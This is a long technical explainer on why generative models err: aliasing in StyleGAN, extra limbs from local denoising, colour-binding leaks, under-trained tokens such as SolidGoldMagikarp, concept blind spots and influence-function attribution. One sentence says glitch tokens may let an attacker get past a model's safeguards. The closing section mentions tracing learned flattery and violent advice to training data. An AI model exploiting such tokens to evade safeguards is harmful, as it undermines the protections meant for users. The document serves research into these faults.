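In videos made with StyleGAN2, a head could turn while the fine detail of its hair or fur stayed at the same pixel coordinates. Karras, Aittala and colleagues traced this to aliasing in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021). A grid of samples can represent a wave only if the wave repeats at most once every two samples. Sampling a faster wave produces a false, slower one. For example, a cosine wave with nine cycles per ten pixels gives the same samples as one with one cycle per ten pixels.

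Generators create aliasing in two ways. The filters that enlarge feature maps leave faint traces of the coarser grid, and the cut-off at zero in nonlinear functions such as ReLU creates sharp corners that contain very high frequencies. Training can amplify these traces and combine them across resolutions until they reveal a pixel's absolute position. Image borders and the random noise that StyleGAN2 adds at each layer also reveal position. The network can then fix texture to image coordinates instead of to the object.

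The researchers wanted a generator that is equivariant, meaning that shifting its input shifts the output by the same amount and changes nothing else. They treated each feature map as samples of a continuous signal and redesigned the layers to suppress frequencies too high for the sampling grid to represent. To apply a nonlinear function, for example, the program doubles the resolution, applies the function, filters out those high frequencies and reduces the resolution again. The table lists the main steps for portraits at 256 × 256. Each row describes a newly trained network that builds on the changes in the rows above.

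| Design | Translation score (dB, higher is better) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 with an input that can be shifted | 16.23 | 4.79 |
| No noise inputs, simpler generator | 19.47 | 5.21 |
| Margin around the image, better enlarging filters | 24.62 | 6.02 |
| Filtered nonlinear functions | 30.60 | 6.35 |
| Stronger filtering in all but the last layers | 43.90 | 4.78 |
| Learned shift and rotation of the input | 45.20 | 4.64 |
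| Separate filter settings for each layer | 63.01 | 4.62 |

The translation score compares a shifted output with the output from a shifted input. On a pixel scale from −1 to +1, 16.23 dB corresponds to a typical error of 0.31, and 63.01 dB to 0.0014. FID worsened at several steps before it recovered, so it would have been a poor guide to which changes to keep.

The researchers also put the noise inputs back into the final design and retrained it, which reduced the translation score from 63.01 to 24.46. Together with the stepwise results, which also came from retrained designs, this is strong evidence that leaked position information causes the sticking. The repaired design took 42% more GPU hours to train at full resolution.

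In StyleGAN3, teeth still did not move correctly when the head turned. Karras and colleagues suspect that the discriminator, which they had left unchanged, is the cause. *Efficient Image Generation with Variadic Attention Heads* (2022) reports bands in the skin texture of nearly every StyleGAN3 sample examined, but not in StyleGAN2 samples. The redesign may have introduced this fault, but the only evidence is a visual comparison of the two models.

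### Local denoising and the third trouser leg

The best noise estimate at every step of diffusion has an exact formula when the set of training images is finite. The formula compares the noisy image with each training image and gives more weight to closer matches. As the noise decreases, a single training image receives nearly all the weight, so a network that matched the formula perfectly could only reproduce its training data. Real diffusion models produce new images, so something must prevent them from matching it perfectly.

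Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, attribute this to two properties of convolutional networks. One is locality, because such a network computes each output pixel from a limited neighbourhood. The other is equivariance, because it uses the same weights at every position. They derived the best estimate possible under both constraints. For a pixel at position *p*, the estimate of its clean value is

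*x̂*(*p*) = Σ *W*_i · *c*_i, summed over all patches *i* of the training images

where *c*_i is the central pixel of patch *i*. The weights *W*_i sum to one and are proportional to

exp(−‖*u*_p − √*ā*_t · *v*_i‖² / (2 · (1 − *ā*_t)))

where *u*_p is the noisy neighbourhood around *p* and *v*_i is the training patch. The noise estimate follows from *x̂*(*p*) by subtraction and rescaling.

Suppose the training set consists of one entirely black image (all −1) and one entirely white image (all +1), the neighbourhood is 3 × 3, and *ā*_t = 0.5. If the nine noisy values around a pixel add up to +1, the white patch receives 94% of the weight. If the nine values around a distant pixel add up to −1, the black patch receives 94% there, so the two pixels move towards different colours. The local version ends with a mixture in which each pixel has the majority colour of its own 3 × 3 neighbourhood, whereas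 the unconstrained formula would use all the pixels together and turn the whole image black or white.

Kamb and Ganguli call an image a patch mosaic if it is new as a whole but each small part resembles part of some training image. Building an image this way can also produce the wrong number of limbs. Kamb and Ganguli measured the neighbourhood that trained networks use and found that it was large in the early, noisy steps and shrank to less than about five pixels in the late ones. At that stage, the network must determine whether a region becomes a trouser leg without information about legs farther away.

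Kamb and Ganguli's networks, trained on small pictures of clothing, produced trousers with three legs and tops with three arms. The formula from their theory produced the same errors when it started from the same noise. They present extra fingers as a familiar example of this kind of error, but they did not test the theory on pictures of hands.

The formula closely predicted individual images. Its median *r*², the share of pixel variation it explained, ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 across datasets and networks, and the researchers had fitted only the changing neighbourhood size to the trained networks. The evidence for the limb explanation is still a correlation between predicted and real outputs. A direct test would be to enlarge the late neighbourhood, retrain the network and count the limbs.

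The researchers did retrain networks for a different part of the theory. Convolutional networks usually surround an image with zeros, which lets them detect its borders. Joining the image's opposite edges instead of adding zeros removes this clue. Networks retrained this way on handwritten digits produced more texture and fewer recognisable digits, as the formula predicted.

### What attention changes

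The theory covers convolutional ResNets and U-Nets without attention, and the tests used simple images of at most 32 × 32 pixels. Design matters even within this group. On faces, the ResNet could use at most 17 × 17 pixels at each step, while the U-Net could use the whole image. The U-Net generated better-structured faces, and a version of the formula that keeps locality but drops equivariance predicted them better.

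Attention allows distant parts of an image to exchange information at every step. Kamb and Ganguli applied their formula unchanged to a U-Net with attention layers and still obtained a median *r*² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula that only memorises. In the largest group of images, the network produced a recognisable object where the formula predicted a less coherent mosaic of similar shape and colour. This suggests that attention makes the parts fit together, but attention may not be the cause, because the researchers did not remove it from the network.

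*Exploring Diffusion Transformer Designs via Grafting* (2025) measured how much attention each layer of the diffusion transformer DiT-XL/2 gives to nearby tokens. In 15 of its 28 layers, more than half of the attention went to tokens within 32 positions in the sequence. Yet replacing the attention in every layer with sliding-window attention worsened FID from 2.27 to 53.9, so the model depends on some long-range attention. Because its architecture lets the regions of a hand exchange information, limited attention range alone does not explain an extra finger in its images.

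Researchers also dispute how much locality explains on its own. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) reports that Lukoianov and colleagues attribute the variety of generated images to the statistics of the data. The paper itself argues that neither the dataset nor locality is sufficient, and that details of a U-Net, such as how it treats borders and how many times it reduces the resolution, also shape the results. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) lists other proposed constraints, including smoothness and stopping training early, but credits the local theories with unusually accurate predictions.

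### How a colour reaches the wrong object

Given the prompt "a red cube and a blue sphere", an image generator may draw a blue cube and a red sphere, or make both objects red. The model has attached a colour to the wrong object, but all the requested concepts are present, unlike in the omissions that the next section covers.

A text encoder first turns the prompt into one vector per token. In a U-Net, cross-attention then carries this information into the image, using queries from the image positions and keys and values from the text tokens. At a position that is turning into the sphere, a head that attends to colours may match "red" and "blue" equally well and give them the same weight. For the head to favour "blue", the key for "blue" must also encode its connection to "sphere". If this connection raises the score of "blue" by 3, the weights shift from 50% each to 95% for "blue" and 5%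 for "red".

The text encoder has to supply that connection, but it can also supply a false one. Its attention layers mix the tokens, so the vector for "sphere" may already contain information about "red" before the image generator receives it. Even correct cross-attention to "sphere" would then bring in the wrong colour.

Recent diffusion transformers give a color more routes to an object. *Training-Free Text-Guided Color Editing with Multi-Modal Diffusion Transformer* (2025) explains that these models join the text and image tokens into one sequence and process it with a single attention operation. Image positions can attend to words and to each other, and words can attend to the image. Red can therefore reach the sphere directly from the word "red", from the part of the image that contains the cube, or through another word that has picked up information from the cube. *Vision-Language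 Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) describes this design in FLUX.2, where the first blocks have separate weights for text and image tokens and later blocks share them.

### Repairs inside the text encoder and the transformer

*Follow the Flow* (2025) traces one kind of leak, in which one item in a prompt changes the meaning of another, to the text encoding in two versions of the diffusion transformer Flux. The researchers repair it with a form of activation patching. They encode the affected item and its description without the rest of the prompt, then replace the item's vectors from the full prompt with the new ones. For the cube and sphere, this would mean encoding "a blue sphere" alone and inserting its vectors into the encoding of the longer prompt.

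Patching reduced leakage more than the comparison method did, but 20% of the test prompts still showed leakage in Flux-Dev and 14% in Flux-Schnell. Patching changed only the encoded text, so the reduction shows that this text caused many of the errors. The remaining errors could come from the transformer or from leakage that the patch did not remove. These percentages are not error rates for colours, because the test prompts had clear intended meanings and concerned misread items in general.

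*DreamRenderer* (2025) looks for the fault inside the transformer. It restricts attention so that each object's image tokens can attend only to one another and to that object's text. In the example, the sphere's tokens can no longer attend directly to "red" or to the cube. Restricting every layer would make a coherent picture harder to produce, so the researchers restricted one of FLUX's 57 joint attention layers at a time and compared the results. They use the strict restriction in the layers that matter most for binding and a looser one in the rest. This is also an intervention on a trained model, and someone has to specify which part of the image belongs to each object.

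The timing of a repair also matters. *DifFRACT* (2026) decomposes the activations of FLUX.1[schnell], which generates an image in four steps, into labelled features. In a test using 12 prompts with three random starts each, suppressing a group of text features for "cat" worked in the first two steps but not in the last two. The test involved an object rather than a colour, but it suggests that a correction to the text tokens has to act early. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) also intervenes early, adjusting 300 of the 1,368 attention heads in FLUX.1-Dev during the first 15 of 30 steps. For attribute errors, its method acts on the tokens of both the object and its attribute.

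None of these repairs retrains the generator, so they cannot show whether a different architecture would learn to bind colours correctly. Retraining with a different text encoder would separate the encoder's contribution from the transformer's. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) makes this comparison for spatial relations, training some generators with a standard text encoder and others with fixed random vectors for each word.

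Binding errors also persist after some fixes. *TexTailor* (2026) adjusts the influence of the text while the model generates an image. It succeeds with "a blue cloud and a white sky", which the unmodified Qwen Image gets wrong, but its failure cases include images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 in which the model still confuses colours and objects.

Current models also have a related leak, in which words meant to appear only as writing in the picture change the rest of the scene. A shop sign that reads "Winter" might bring snow into a summer street. *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (2026) tested six models on 60 such unwanted changes, and counted a change as successful if the best of six attempts passed a threshold. The success rate was 98.3% for GPT-Image-2, 91.7% for Qwen-Image and 78.3% for Z-Image-Turbo. Taking the best of six attempts makes these rates higher than a user would see with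 ordinary prompts. Because the test intervenes on the input, it shows that the written words affect the scene but does not locate the fault inside the network. The researchers conclude that the leak is not specific to one architecture.

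## Finding concepts and words that training left out

Gaps in a model's training data are hard to notice in its outputs, which show only what the model produces. An analyst can find many of the missing words and word fragments by examining the model's weights. Researchers can measure what is missing from generated images by comparing them with real ones, but it is much harder to show that the training data caused the omissions.

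### Tokens that a model has rarely or never seen

A language model's vocabulary comes from a tokenizer, a program that splits text into tokens. Developers usually train the tokenizer separately from the model, on less text. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes. It finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is large enough.

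If a string is common in the text used to build the tokenizer but absent from the text used to train the model, the model has a token it never learned to use. The best-known case is SolidGoldMagikarp, an online username. A prompt containing such a token can make a model invent things or write gibberish, and an attacker may be able to use the token to get past the model's safeguards.

Byte-pair encoding also keeps the fragments it merges into longer tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary contains both "TheNitromeFan", another username, and "TheNitrome", a fragment used to build it. The tokenizer uses the longer token whenever the full name appears, so the shorter one hardly ever occurs.

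Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, showed how to find these under-trained tokens without access to the training text. Each token has a row in the output matrix, which determines its score. At every step, training lowers the scores of all tokens except the correct one, so every row changes. Tokens that are never correct receive only these downward corrections, and their rows end up pointing in similar directions. Land and Bartolo average the rows of some unused tokens, such as placeholders, to get a reference vector *u*. They then measure how far the row *e* of each other token is from that direction:

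distance = 1 − (*e* · *u*) / (‖*e*‖ · ‖*u*‖)

If *u* = (3, 4), a token with the row (4, 3) has a distance of 1 − 24/25 = 0.04, which makes it a strong candidate. A token with the row (4, −3) has a distance of 1.

Many models store their input embeddings separately from the output matrix. In these models, a very short input embedding also suggests that a token was rare in training. Weight decay shrinks weights slightly at each step, but otherwise training changes a token's embedding only when the token occurs in the input. If decay removed 0.01% per step, an embedding with no other changes would fall to about 1/22,000 of its original length after 100,000 steps. This depends on the training settings, however. The first version of the open language model OLMo had no weight decay, so finding its under-trained tokens requires the output matrix.

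Both measures only rank the tokens, so Land and Bartolo tested the 2% most suspicious ones by putting each into repetitive prompts that would make an ordinary token very likely to come next. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% in every prompt.

OLMo v1.7 allowed a direct check of the method because counts of how often each token occurred in its training text were available. The embedding measures followed these counts closely, from the rarest tokens to the most common. Prompting the model with all 49,575 testable tokens confirmed 191 as under-trained. Prompting with only the 993 that the measures ranked as most suspicious confirmed 175 (178 in the paper's table of results), so testing only those tokens misses few under-trained ones.

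### Mismatched text as the cause

The results for six models suggest why some have so many more of these tokens than others.

| Model | Origin of the tokenizer | Tokens tested | Confirmed as under-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2's own | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Trained on the same data as the model | 993 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 993 | 178 |
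| Llama 3 8B | OpenAI's cl100k, extended | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | OpenAI's cl100k, extended | 2,966 | 2,450 |

GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different text, and it has three times as many under-trained tokens as GPT-2. One of them is SolidGoldMagikarp, which the test did not flag in GPT-2. OLMo uses GPT-NeoX's tokenizer and has almost 18 times as many under-trained tokens as GPT-NeoX. Both differences arise because the tokenizer and the model were trained on different text.

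The number of under-trained tokens also varies between models with the same vocabulary from the same developer, so the vocabulary is not the only influence. Land and Bartolo confirmed 3,161 in Google's Gemma 2B but only 800 in Gemma 7B. The figure for Qwen1.5 is probably too low, because 83% of the tested tokens failed and more probably lie beyond the 2% cut-off. In most models, the confirmed tokens made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary.

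Land and Bartolo could trace some tokens in StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code, to their origin because the tokenizer's training text is public. Several long tokens came from a single document that repeats placeholder Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be. Swiss German words came from a file of solutions to a word game, sorted by dialect. Because one document can create a token, Land and Bartolo suggest limiting how much each document counts towards a merge. They also advise developers to train the tokenizer on text that is representative of the model's training text, prepare both texts in the same way, and look for under-trained tokens after a small test run, when problems are still easy to fix.

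These counts describe models from 2024 and earlier, but researchers are still working on the problem. *MUTANT* (2025) tests a redesigned tokenizer by comparing two versions of a small Llama model, trained with tokenizers that shared the first 90% of their vocabulary. For the last 10%, one tokenizer continued to merge fragments of words, while the other could also merge whole words into phrases. The version with phrases had far fewer under-trained tokens by the embedding measure. Both tokenizers learned from the same text, so the number of under-trained tokens depends on how a tokenizer fills its vocabulary as well as on the text it learns from.

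Other methods look at what a suspicious token does inside the model. According to *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025), one detector looks for unusual attention patterns and middle-layer activations, while another looks for tokens that leave the model highly uncertain about the next token. *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes a repair that splits the affected text into different tokens without changing the model's weights.

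The output matrix can also reveal the opposite problem, words that appeared too often in the training text. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) analyses the directions along which the rows of this matrix vary most. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, some of the strongest directions correspond to groups of ethically concerning words. The paper infers that these words were too common in the training text, since rare words could not produce such strong directions.

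### Comparing generated images with real ones

Unlike a token, which has its own row of weights, a visual concept such as a bird feeder has no labelled place in an image generator, so researchers look for missing concepts in the pictures it generates. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) do this without choosing in advance which concepts to check.

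The method starts with a real image and its caption from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned images from the web. A generator produces a second image from the same caption. DINOv2, a vision transformer, converts both images into activations, and a sparse autoencoder then represents each image's activations using a few of the 32,000 concepts in its dictionary.

An ordinary sparse autoencoder can learn a noticeably different dictionary from one training run to the next. The researchers made the dictionary more stable by requiring each of its directions to be a weighted average of activations from real data.

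The comparison uses each concept's average activation over all the real images and over all the generated ones:

*δ* = σ(mean in generated images − mean in real images)

The sigmoid function σ turns a difference of zero into 0.5. The researchers call a concept suppressed if *δ* is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9. Suppose the concept labelled "bird feeder" has an average activation of 3.0 in the real images and 0.5 in the generated ones. The difference is −2.5, so

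*δ* = 1 / (1 + *e*^2.5) = 0.076

and the concept counts as suppressed. With an average of 2.0 in the generated images, *δ* would be 0.27, which is within the normal range. (The paper also writes *δ* as a ratio of probabilities. That expression has the opposite sign if the activations are read as energies, as the paper's terminology implies, so the version with averages is the one to use.)

The fixed cut-offs make the formula better at finding changes in common or strongly active concepts than at detecting when rare ones disappear. A value of 0.1 corresponds to a difference of about −2.2. Activations in this autoencoder are never negative, so a concept whose average in the real images is below 2.2 can't count as suppressed, even if the generator never produces it. For example, a concept with an activation of 50 in one real image out of 100, and zero in the rest, has an average of 0.5. If it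 vanished, *δ* would still be 0.38.

### Blind spots in four generators

Bohacek and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky on 10,000 image-caption pairs. In all four, the distribution of differences had a longer tail on the suppressed side, which means the models left concepts out more strongly than they overproduced them. The skewness, which would be zero for a symmetrical distribution, was −0.54 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, −0.40 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PixArt, and −0.23 for Kandinsky.

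Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the blank white areas of documents. Exaggerated concepts included palm trees, wooden backgrounds and dark shadows under animals. Some gaps appeared in only one model, such as a pan that Kandinsky left out but the other three drew. All four failed to reproduce the solid white of a document, even though the caption mentioned it.

The researchers also correlated the *δ* values of different models across all the concepts. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a correlation of 0.82 with Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a similar architecture and training procedure, but only 0.41 with PixArt and 0.46 with Kandinsky. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two models have in common, which is about two thirds for the Stable Diffusion pair and about a fifth for the other two pairs.

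A small difference does not always mean that a generator understood the caption. Bohacek and colleagues found that some pairs with almost no difference contained pictures that seemed to copy templates from the training data, such as a standard outline of a piece of clothing. A developer who used the average difference as a quality score would reward this copying.

All four generators are old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may not have the same gaps. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) compares real photographs with images from more recent models, including Flux 1.1, GPT-Image-1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. This comparison is related to the blind-spot method but does not apply it, because it uses named concepts such as grass, plastic and spotted patterns.

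### Objects that GANs left out

*Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) made a similar comparison earlier, using labels that people had chosen. A separate network assigned every pixel to one of 336 object classes, and the researchers measured the average area of each class in 10,000 generated images and 10,000 training images. A GAN trained on photographs of churches produced too few people, cars and fences. The same type of GAN trained on bedrooms left out many people, cushions, carpets and lamps.

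To find out how large a difference could arise by chance, the researchers also compared two random samples of real bedroom photographs. They measured each difference using the Fréchet segmentation distance, which increases as the average areas of the classes and the relationships between them diverge. The distance between the two real samples was 5.6. The distance from real images was 22.6 for StyleGAN, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 428.4 for an older design called WGAN-GP. The same control would be useful for the 32,000 concepts, many of which may occur in only a few of the 10,000 images.

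Area statistics show that a generator draws too few people, but not whether it could draw a particular person. Bau and colleagues therefore tried to make the generator reproduce real photographs. Searching for the original input of a 15-layer generator did not work well, so they searched for the activations entering its later layers. This is easier because the later layers can make every image that the full generator can. It also means that if the later layers cannot produce a person in a photograph, the full generator can't either.

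The search recreated the generator's own images with a correlation above 99%. With real photographs, the generator often reproduced the scene but left out the person or the fence altogether instead of drawing a distorted version, which explains why the omissions are hard to notice. These failures are strong evidence of a gap in what the generator learned. However, the search may work less well on photographs than on generated images, and it favoured activations close to those the early layers normally produce.

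In this study, the researchers compared the generated images with the training set, so the missing objects were definitely in the training data. Rarity does not fully explain the omissions. In the church photographs, people were more common than fountains, yet the generator underrepresented people more. Bau and colleagues leave the reason open.

The way GANs learn may be part of the reason they leave things out. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (Li and Malik, 2018) reviews two explanations. One is that a discriminator of limited size cannot in general detect that part of the data is missing, so the generator receives no signal to add it. The other is that some GANs effectively minimise a measure that heavily penalises producing implausible images but only mildly penalises leaving out plausible ones. A GAN that draws people badly may therefore do better by not drawing them.

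This explanation concerns the training method, not the data. It does not directly apply to diffusion models, which learn without a discriminator. Their training measures the error on every training image it uses, so omitting a concept always raises the average error, though only slightly if the concept is rare.

### How far missing data explains the blind spots

Bohacek and colleagues tested whether diffusion models have larger gaps for rare concepts. For each concept, they counted how many of the 10,000 real images activated it and compared this count with how much the concept differed between real and generated images. The differences tended to be small for common concepts and large for rare ones, especially suppressed ones. They conclude that many blind spots arise because concepts are rare in the data, and suggest adding examples of rare concepts or giving them more weight in training.

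Their evidence is consistent with that conclusion but does not establish it, because they measured frequency in the sample and not in the full training data. The sample contains about one in every 500,000 images in LAION-5B. A concept that occurs in one image out of 100,000 would probably not appear in the sample, yet the full collection would contain about 50,000 examples of it. We cannot tell from the sample whether 50,000 examples are too few.

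Some of the gaps may come from the captions used in the test, because captions from the web often describe a product or a page rather than everything in the picture. A photograph captioned "Gift ideas for the garden" might contain a bird feeder, but a generator that draws a watering can instead has still followed the caption. Bohacek and colleagues attribute some of the largest differences between individual images to vague or inaccurate captions. The GANs in the earlier study received no captions, so captions cannot explain their omissions.

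The method also analyzes only the pictures, using DINOv2 and the sparse autoencoder, and does not examine the generator's own activations. If DINOv2 does not represent a concept well, the comparison will miss it. If a generator draws bird feeders with an unusual texture, DINOv2 may respond to them less strongly, and the feeders could appear to be missing when they are only badly drawn. Even when a concept is truly missing from the pictures, the method can't show whether the generator never learned it or represents it internally without drawing it.

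The differences between models are also evidence against a purely data-based explanation. Bohacek and colleagues describe all four generators as trained on LAION-5B, yet Stable Diffusion 1.5 shares only about a fifth of its variation in *δ* with PixArt or Kandinsky. The developers may have selected different images and captions from the collection, so the data could still be the cause. But Bohacek and colleagues attribute gaps shared by all models mainly to the data, and gaps found in only one model to its training or capacity.

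Bohacek and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version further trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of outputs, one of them marked as preferred. The concepts in the DPO version's images were closer to those in the real images, with a lower median difference and less variation. Further training can therefore correct at least part of the mismatch without a change in architecture. The comparison does not show which missing concepts came back, or whether the preferred images contained them.

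A direct test would be to add captioned images of a suppressed concept to the training data, retrain the same generator, and compare it with one retrained with the same number of unrelated images added instead. Researchers have run similar tests on vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text.

### Visual information that a model encodes but does not use

In a typical vision-language model, an encoder turns the image into vectors, a small network called a projector converts them into a form the language model can process, and the language model writes the answer. In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (2024), Zhang, Unell and colleagues studied why such models often fail to name an object that their encoder can recognise.

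LLaVA1.5-7B, an open model, named the correct object in 22.8% of images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Accuracy rose to 47.6% when the model had to choose the most probable class name, with a correction for names that are likely regardless of the image. Its encoder, a version of CLIP, reached 74.8% on its own by comparing the image with the class names.

A linear probe of the language model's last layer identified the class with 77.1% accuracy, so the information had passed through the whole network without affecting many of the answers. But the probe had the advantage of learning from the labelled ImageNet training set. LLaVA may have contained the information needed to distinguish two breeds of dog without having learned which breed had which name.

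The training data supports this explanation. LLaVA's image-and-text data is public, so Zhang and colleagues could count class names in the data the model was trained on, which the study of image generators did not do. Accuracy was 82.7% for classes with more than 10,000 mentions and 3.0% for those with fewer than 10. The encoder alone showed no relationship between accuracy and mentions on the same classes, so the rare ones were not simply harder to recognise.

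The researchers trained LLaVA further on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet images, together with its original 665,000 instruction examples. Its accuracy rose from 22.8% to 84.4%, so the architecture was capable of the task. The format of the added data mattered less. On three smaller sets of images, training on captions that mentioned the object worked nearly as well as training on questions that asked for its name. For flowers, accuracy rose from 5.9% to 92.0% with captions and to 97.6% with questions.

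The improvement also carried over to Zhang and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, which require the model to recognise an object and know something about it, such as the native region of a guinea pig. Accuracy rose by 11.8 points to 49.8%. The original model scored 55.9% when told the object's name, so better recognition closed about two thirds of the gap. But training on ImageNet alone reduced the score to 30.6%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A developer who adds data on missing concepts therefore has to keep enough of the old data for the model to retain its other abilities.

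### When naming is not the problem

Some visual tasks require no knowledge of names. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models on six of them. In one, a dot marks a point in a photograph, and the model has to find the same point among four labelled dots in a second photograph of the scene. To test the encoder alone, the researchers used a method that requires no training: they compared the encoder's vector at the first dot with its vectors at the other four and chose the most similar.

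The table gives results, in per cent, for models that use DINOv2 as the encoder. The last column shows accuracy when the model received a blank image.

| Task | Encoder alone | Whole model | Blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same point in another view | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Matching part of a similar object | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Part with the same function | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Nearer of two objects | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
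| Image in the same art style | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Different object among several | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

On the first two tasks, the whole model did better with a blank image than with the real one. It also chose answers in a similar pattern with both images, which suggests that it relied mostly on the language model's biases, such as a tendency to choose the letter A.

The comparison somewhat favours the encoder, because the researchers' program had the dots' locations, while the whole model had to find the dots, read their labels and interpret the question. But the information was not lost after the encoder. In the four tasks where Fu and colleagues applied the same method to the projector and the language model's layers, it generally continued to work, although accuracy sometimes fell sharply in the last layer.

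They then trained each of the three parts separately on 5,000 examples per task, adjusting the same number of parameters each time. Training the language model helped most. On the point-matching tasks, its attention to the marked points increased, and it favoured certain letters less. Before training, 49% of its answers on the first task would have had to change for the letters to occur as often as they did in the correct answers. Training reduced this to 12%. The improvement was smaller for finding the different object, a task that may require more than a small adjustment.

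Zhang and colleagues had found that training only the projector was enough for naming objects. The two results are compatible if the tasks require training different parts of the model. A projector can learn to move the vector for a guinea pig closer to the words "guinea pig", but comparing points in two images requires the language model to attend to the right positions.

Training on added examples therefore fixed object naming and improved most of the other tasks. Fu and colleagues used this training to locate the weakness, and they do not recommend training on each task as a general solution. The improvement also does not prove that the original data was the only cause, because the extra training both supplied new examples and adjusted how the language model used attention.

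The language model is not always the weak part. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025), researchers ablated attention in three vision-language models with CLIP encoders so that the image vectors contained less information about their surroundings. The language models largely made up for the loss.

Some of the unused information can be recovered without new data. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, use the attention in a model's deeper layers to find the parts of an image that matter for a question, then mask the rest. The masking improved accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without further training. The models had already located useful evidence in those images, so a shortage of training examples cannot fully explain their wrong answers.

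## Tracing unwanted behaviour to training examples

Examples in the training data can also cause faults. For instance, if a preference pair marks the worse of two answers as better, a language model trained on it learns to give more answers like the worse one. Training-data attribution estimates which examples caused a behaviour, so that a developer can remove or correct them and retrain the model. It ranks existing examples, so it cannot reveal a concept that the data omits.

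The most direct method is to retrain the model without one example and see what changes. *Concept-TRAK* (2025), which attributes concepts in diffusion models to training data, notes that this gives exact answers but takes far too much computation for large models. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining the model.

### Removing one number from three

Suppose a model has a single weight *θ* and always outputs it. Its training examples are the numbers 1, 2 and 9, and its loss on example *x*_i is ½(*θ* − *x*_i)². Training sets *θ* to the mean, which is 4. An influence function estimates that removing example *i* from *n* examples shifts the weights by about

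(1/*n*) · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*_i

The gradient ∇*L*_i gives the direction in which the loss on that example rises fastest. The Hessian *H* contains the second derivatives of the average loss, which describe how sharply that loss curves around the trained weights. In directions where it curves sharply, removing the example moves the weights less, because moving them would quickly raise the loss on the other examples.

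For the 9, the gradient is 4 − 9 = −5, and *H* is 1. The estimated shift is −5/3, or −1.67, which takes *θ* from 4 to 2.33. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5.

The estimate has the right direction but is only two thirds of the actual shift. The formula treats removal as a tiny change in an example's weight, but here the 9 is a third of the data. In this model, the exact shift has *n* − 1 in the denominator where the estimate has *n*, so the error would be negligible with 3,000 examples. Even with three, the formula correctly ranks the 9 as the most influential, followed by the 1 and the 2.

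Developers usually want to explain a behaviour rather than a weight. If *φ* is a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a particular answer, removing example *i* changes it by about

(1/*n*) · ∇*φ* · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*_i

where ∇*φ* describes how *φ* depends on each weight.

In a model with 7 billion weights, *H* would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store or invert. Researchers therefore use approximations such as EK-FAC, which builds a simplified version for each layer from much smaller matrices. The program also has to compute a gradient for every training example and, according to *Concept-TRAK*, recompute these gradients for every new question. An earlier method, TRAK, randomly projects each gradient onto far fewer dimensions so the program can store and reuse it.

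The estimates are also less reliable than they are for three numbers. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that retraining would end near it. Training of large networks usually stops short of a minimum, and a second run can end at quite different weights.

### From a single answer to a concept

Another weakness of influence functions is that, when *φ* is the probability of one specific text, the examples they rank highest can be related to that text mainly through shared words. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies that found this. In one of them, an ordinary keyword search matched or beat influence methods at finding the training text behind a fact.

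Flattery and harmful advice can take many forms, so no single answer represents either well. Kowal and colleagues therefore measure the strength of a concept in the model's activations instead of the probability of an answer. If *v* is the concept's direction and *a* the activations at one layer, the strength is *v* · *a*, and its gradient replaces ∇*φ*. The direction can come from a linear probe or from an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

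In one example, a model had learned to give violent advice about revenge. The answer being traced also happened to mention identity checks and privacy. The ordinary influence function gave high scores to training data about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence gave high scores to data about crime, oppression and conspiracy theories.

This substitution does nothing to reduce the cost, but the researchers derive two much cheaper scores from it. They ignore *H* and the different ways in which the weights affect the training and test examples. What remains is the direction in which a training example pushes the activations, and they approximate it by subtracting the model's own answer from the answer in the training data. This gives the projection difference, a score from Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors:

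*v* · (*a*_training − *a*_own)

A persona vector is the direction in a model's activation space that corresponds to a character trait. Researchers find it by averaging the activations for answers that show the trait and subtracting the average for answers that do not. The vector filter is a simpler score that leaves out the model's own answer and uses only *v* · *a*_training, the dot product of the persona vector and the activations for the training answer.

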